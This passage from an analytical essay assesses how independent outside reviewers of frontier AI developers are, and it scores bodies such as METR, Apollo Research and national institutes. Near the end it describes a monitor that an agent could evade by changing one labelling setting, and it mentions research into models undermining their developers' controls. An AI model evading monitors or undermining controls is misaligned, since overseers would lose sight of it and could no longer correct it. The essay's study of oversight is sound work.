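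As with political parties, a reviewer's founders and funding show where pressure might come from, but they don't reliably show whether the reviewer gave in to it. It also matters whether a reviewer can turn to someone else for support, as Poland's satellite parties could in 1989. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a reviewer may worry that if one drops it, the others will be less willing to hire it. Government money or a wide range of donors would reduce that fear.

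### What three published sets of criteria would miss

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors whose pay does not depend on the result, who keep auditing separate from consulting, and who wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. It also recommends that no single client provide a material share of an audit firm's income. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but the paper suggests that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that divided its work equally among six of them would get about 17% of its fees from each.

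The rule on shares is fairly loose. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company, but other team members may keep theirs if they disclose it, because so many experts hold such shares that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. An auditor might also own part of a developer through a stock-market fund, and Brundage and colleagues leave such cases to future standards. They acknowledge that a lead auditor with no shares could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

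Arthur Andersen would have passed the revenue test while it approved Enron's accounts. Brundage and colleagues recognise that reviewers want to be invited back, but a ban on owning shares does not remove that incentive. It also does not protect a government reviewer who has no shares or clients but could lose his job if a minister disliked his report. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, so some reviewers helped write the rules for judging them.

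*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) addresses reviewers' reliance on repeat business. An independent verification organisation is a licensed outside reviewer, an idea that has become popular with American legislators. Under the paper's proposal, developers would have to pay into a common fund. One body would decide which reviewers were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. An arbitrator would make the final decision when a company refused to hand over evidence. The administrator would also reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original reviewers could veto.

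No American law yet creates all of this. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official designation but doesn't require developers to use them. A federal discussion draft released in June would put CAISI in charge of licensing most reviewers of frontier models, but the centre still had no permanent head in November.

If someone applied the proposal to today's reviewers, most would fail because a developer invited them. The proposal therefore couldn't distinguish METR, which has published disagreements with Anthropic, from a consultant who would never publish any. It is also less clear about how to handle shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues repeat a warning that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and could form an ideological "monoculture", but leave how to measure this to further research. Assigning reviewers independently would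 not help much if all the qualified ones thought alike.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case of Kenya's AI safety institute, which in 2025 designed fraud and phishing tasks for an international test of AI agents. There is no record that the institute ran any models itself. Canada's institute was in a similar position across three such exercises, so national poverty can't be the whole explanation. The paper therefore distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs.

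To assess independence, it then asks whether evaluators can choose what to test without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue from one model release to the next, and test aggressively without risking their access. In twelve African projects, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

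The distinction between design authority and control of infrastructure is still useful for frontier AI. METR had little of either when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its new pilot at OpenAI gives it more design authority, but OpenAI still controls nearly all the infrastructure.

This framework would miss the problem of METR's donors because it doesn't cover a donor's ties to a developer. It treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control because a provider of models or computing power can't withdraw it. It also leaves out transparency and legal protection for auditors, as its authors say, and doesn't cover whether anyone has to act on a finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded reviews "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

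### Six tests applied to seven bodies

The surviving political questions and the published criteria can be combined into six tests:

- Appointment: who chooses the reviewers, and who can remove them?
- Money: who pays, and could they stop because of a finding?
- Access: can the reviewers see what they need, and who decides?
- Publication: can they publish an unwelcome finding and the evidence for it?
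- Response to criticism: has a developer changed anything because of them, at some cost to itself?
- Power to compel: can they demand evidence, delay a release or impose a penalty?

In the table, "unknown" marks what outsiders cannot currently establish.

| Body | Appointment | Money | Access | Publication | Response to criticism | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Taxpayers; developers supply computing power for one fund | Voluntary | Publishes adverse findings; developers' right to cut them unknown | OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards; whether the fix worked is unknown | None |
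| CAISI | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | Voluntary; testing framework unpublished | Little recently; who clears findings unknown | OpenAI fixed two weaknesses | None |
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Three governments and a private fund; amounts unknown | Existing research only | Needs no UN approval | Unknown | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees have no financial stake | Unknown | Appointments are public; any criticism unknown | Unknown | Can choose and remove some directors; cannot block a release |
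| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI directors, from among themselves | No separate funding known | Will get Transluce's full findings; the rest unknown | Confidential | Unknown | Can halt a release |
| METR | Runs itself; developers decide whether to invite it | Donors; free use of models | Broad at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Conclusions, but companies can remove evidence | Anthropic and OpenAI made changes; cost unknown | None |
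| Apollo Research | Runs itself; developers decide whether to invite it | Fees; share from each developer unknown | Limited at OpenAI | Can explain the limits; needs confirmation of what staff say | Anthropic retrained a model; cost unknown | None |

Developers created the only two bodies with any power, and outsiders know least about those two. Outsiders know much more about METR and Apollo, neither of which can compel a developer to do anything.

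In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute. If Apollo hasn't grown since then, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are at least 30% of its workforce. A small organisation that commits so many people to one developer could find it hard to withdraw, whatever its rules on conflicts of interest.

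Adding up a reviewer's marks on the separate tests would be a mistake, because a reviewer has to find a fault, report it and get the developer to act, and success at two of these steps can't make up for failure at the third. Suppose a reviewer finds 80% of serious faults, reports 80% of those and gets the developer to correct half of what it reports. It then gets 32% of serious faults corrected (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). If it found only 5% of serious faults, with the other rates unchanged, that figure would fall to 2%.

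### Three imagined reviewers

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, is fairly close to a board that a developer funds entirely but whose members it can't dismiss. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, and how a separate group of trustees must agree before anyone ends a member's contract.

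Such a board would completely break the rule against depending on one client. But the developer couldn't punish this year's report by stopping this year's money, so the board could be a check if it had good access and a right to publish. Meta tops up the trust from time to time, so when the money runs low, members who want their board to survive have a reason to worry about how their reports will affect the next payment. A board with five years of funding left is more independent than the same board with five months left. Compulsory fees largely avoid this problem. US drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and a company can't withhold them because it dislikes a strict reviewer.

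The next reviewer takes no money from developers, chooses its own staff and may publish whatever it likes, but no developer will show it anything. It can criticise public documents, as the Midas Project does. Its opinion of an unreleased model deserves little more weight than that of any other well-informed reader.

A reviewer that is denied access can at least report the refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal against a company that gives no good reason for it, as financial auditors do. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result, so that a company can't improve its report by hiding information. A refusal is stronger evidence of a flaw when developers of sound models rarely refuse. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious flaw, and that developers refuse access to 60% of the flawed ones and, to protect trade secrets, 30% of the sound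 ones. A refusal then raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 33%. If secure testing rooms and a fair arbitrator cut refusals for sound models to 5%, while the rate for flawed models stayed at 60%, a refusal would raise it to 75%.

The last of the three publishes a critical report every month. It has complained about a confusing privacy menu and the chatbot's clumsy Welsh, and the developer thanked it and fixed both within a week. It has never asked whether the company monitors its internal agents. Anyone who counted only criticisms and corrections would rank this reviewer above METR. A Just Russia would also have scored well on that measure for its attacks on local bureaucrats.

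A reader could guard against this by writing down which findings would hurt the developer most before opening the reports, then checking whether the reviewer looked for any of them. These subjects are harmless only in that criticism of them does the developer little damage. A bad privacy menu may matter a lot to the people who use it, and Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for outside review concentrate on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms. Leaving biological weapons to somebody else doesn't make an accessibility specialist tame. Suspicion is more justified if a reviewer claims to cover safety in general, or if the developer picked the reviewer's subjects.

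### How a developer could pass on paper

Developers that know the tests can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that people who have to meet a target tend to pursue it instead of the outcome it was supposed to measure.

A developer could hand the choice of reviewers to an outside committee whose members all come from the same small circle. It could replace fees with free computing power, which the reviewer might find just as hard to give up. It could also grant excellent access at a convenient moment. Charnock and colleagues point out that even a fixed schedule gives developers time to tidy up. Staff might also move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators can't see.

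Publication rules also leave room for tame opposition. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of a review's findings as long as the public learned that the review took place. They accept that the clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they want guarantees that developers can't block findings. A developer could also leave some minor faults for the reviewer to find, then fix them promptly to look responsive.

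Even a power to compel can have little practical effect if the threshold for using it is high enough. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic suggested a draft bill to Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. There are reasonable arguments for reserving drastic powers for drastic cases, but a reviewer who found that a company had stopped monitoring its agents might struggle to show that any particular catastrophe was imminent.

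Good auditors could catch some of these tricks, but probably not a determined deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Auditors lack, for example, a reliable way to track how a company uses its computing power, which might reveal that it had trained a model without telling them.

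### Evidence that is hard to stage

A developer can't easily fake an expensive concession, such as a postponed launch, because a staged delay costs as much as a real one. It could still take credit for a delay that was going to happen anyway, but that would be harder if the reviewer's finding were dated and the launch date had been announced beforehand.

Direct tests of working systems are also hard to run. During its pilot at Anthropic in March, METR found that one monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing a single setting could give an agent's activity a different label, so that it avoided the monitor entirely. An accurate document describing the monitor could still have left this out. Charnock and colleagues report METR's view that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

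Such tests are harder to prepare for when they are unannounced. Inspectors already make unannounced visits to nuclear facilities and to food and drug factories. A developer with a month's notice can rewrite its procedures and coach its staff, but one with only an afternoon's notice can't rebuild its monitoring. Having a second team repeat some of the tests, as in Gujarat, would also expose a reviewer who had agreed to go easy, as long as the developer couldn't choose that team or know in advance which tests it would repeat.

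A reviewer can make later interference easier to see by publishing its questions before it starts. On 16 November, Apollo Research announced the four questions it would investigate at OpenAI, including whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo would be unable to tell whether the models can act against users. Readers can compare Apollo's eventual answers with its announced questions. Apollo complained less than three weeks after announcing a four-month stay, while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation for nearly all of its work there. A developer staging a friendly review would have had little reason to arrange such a complaint.
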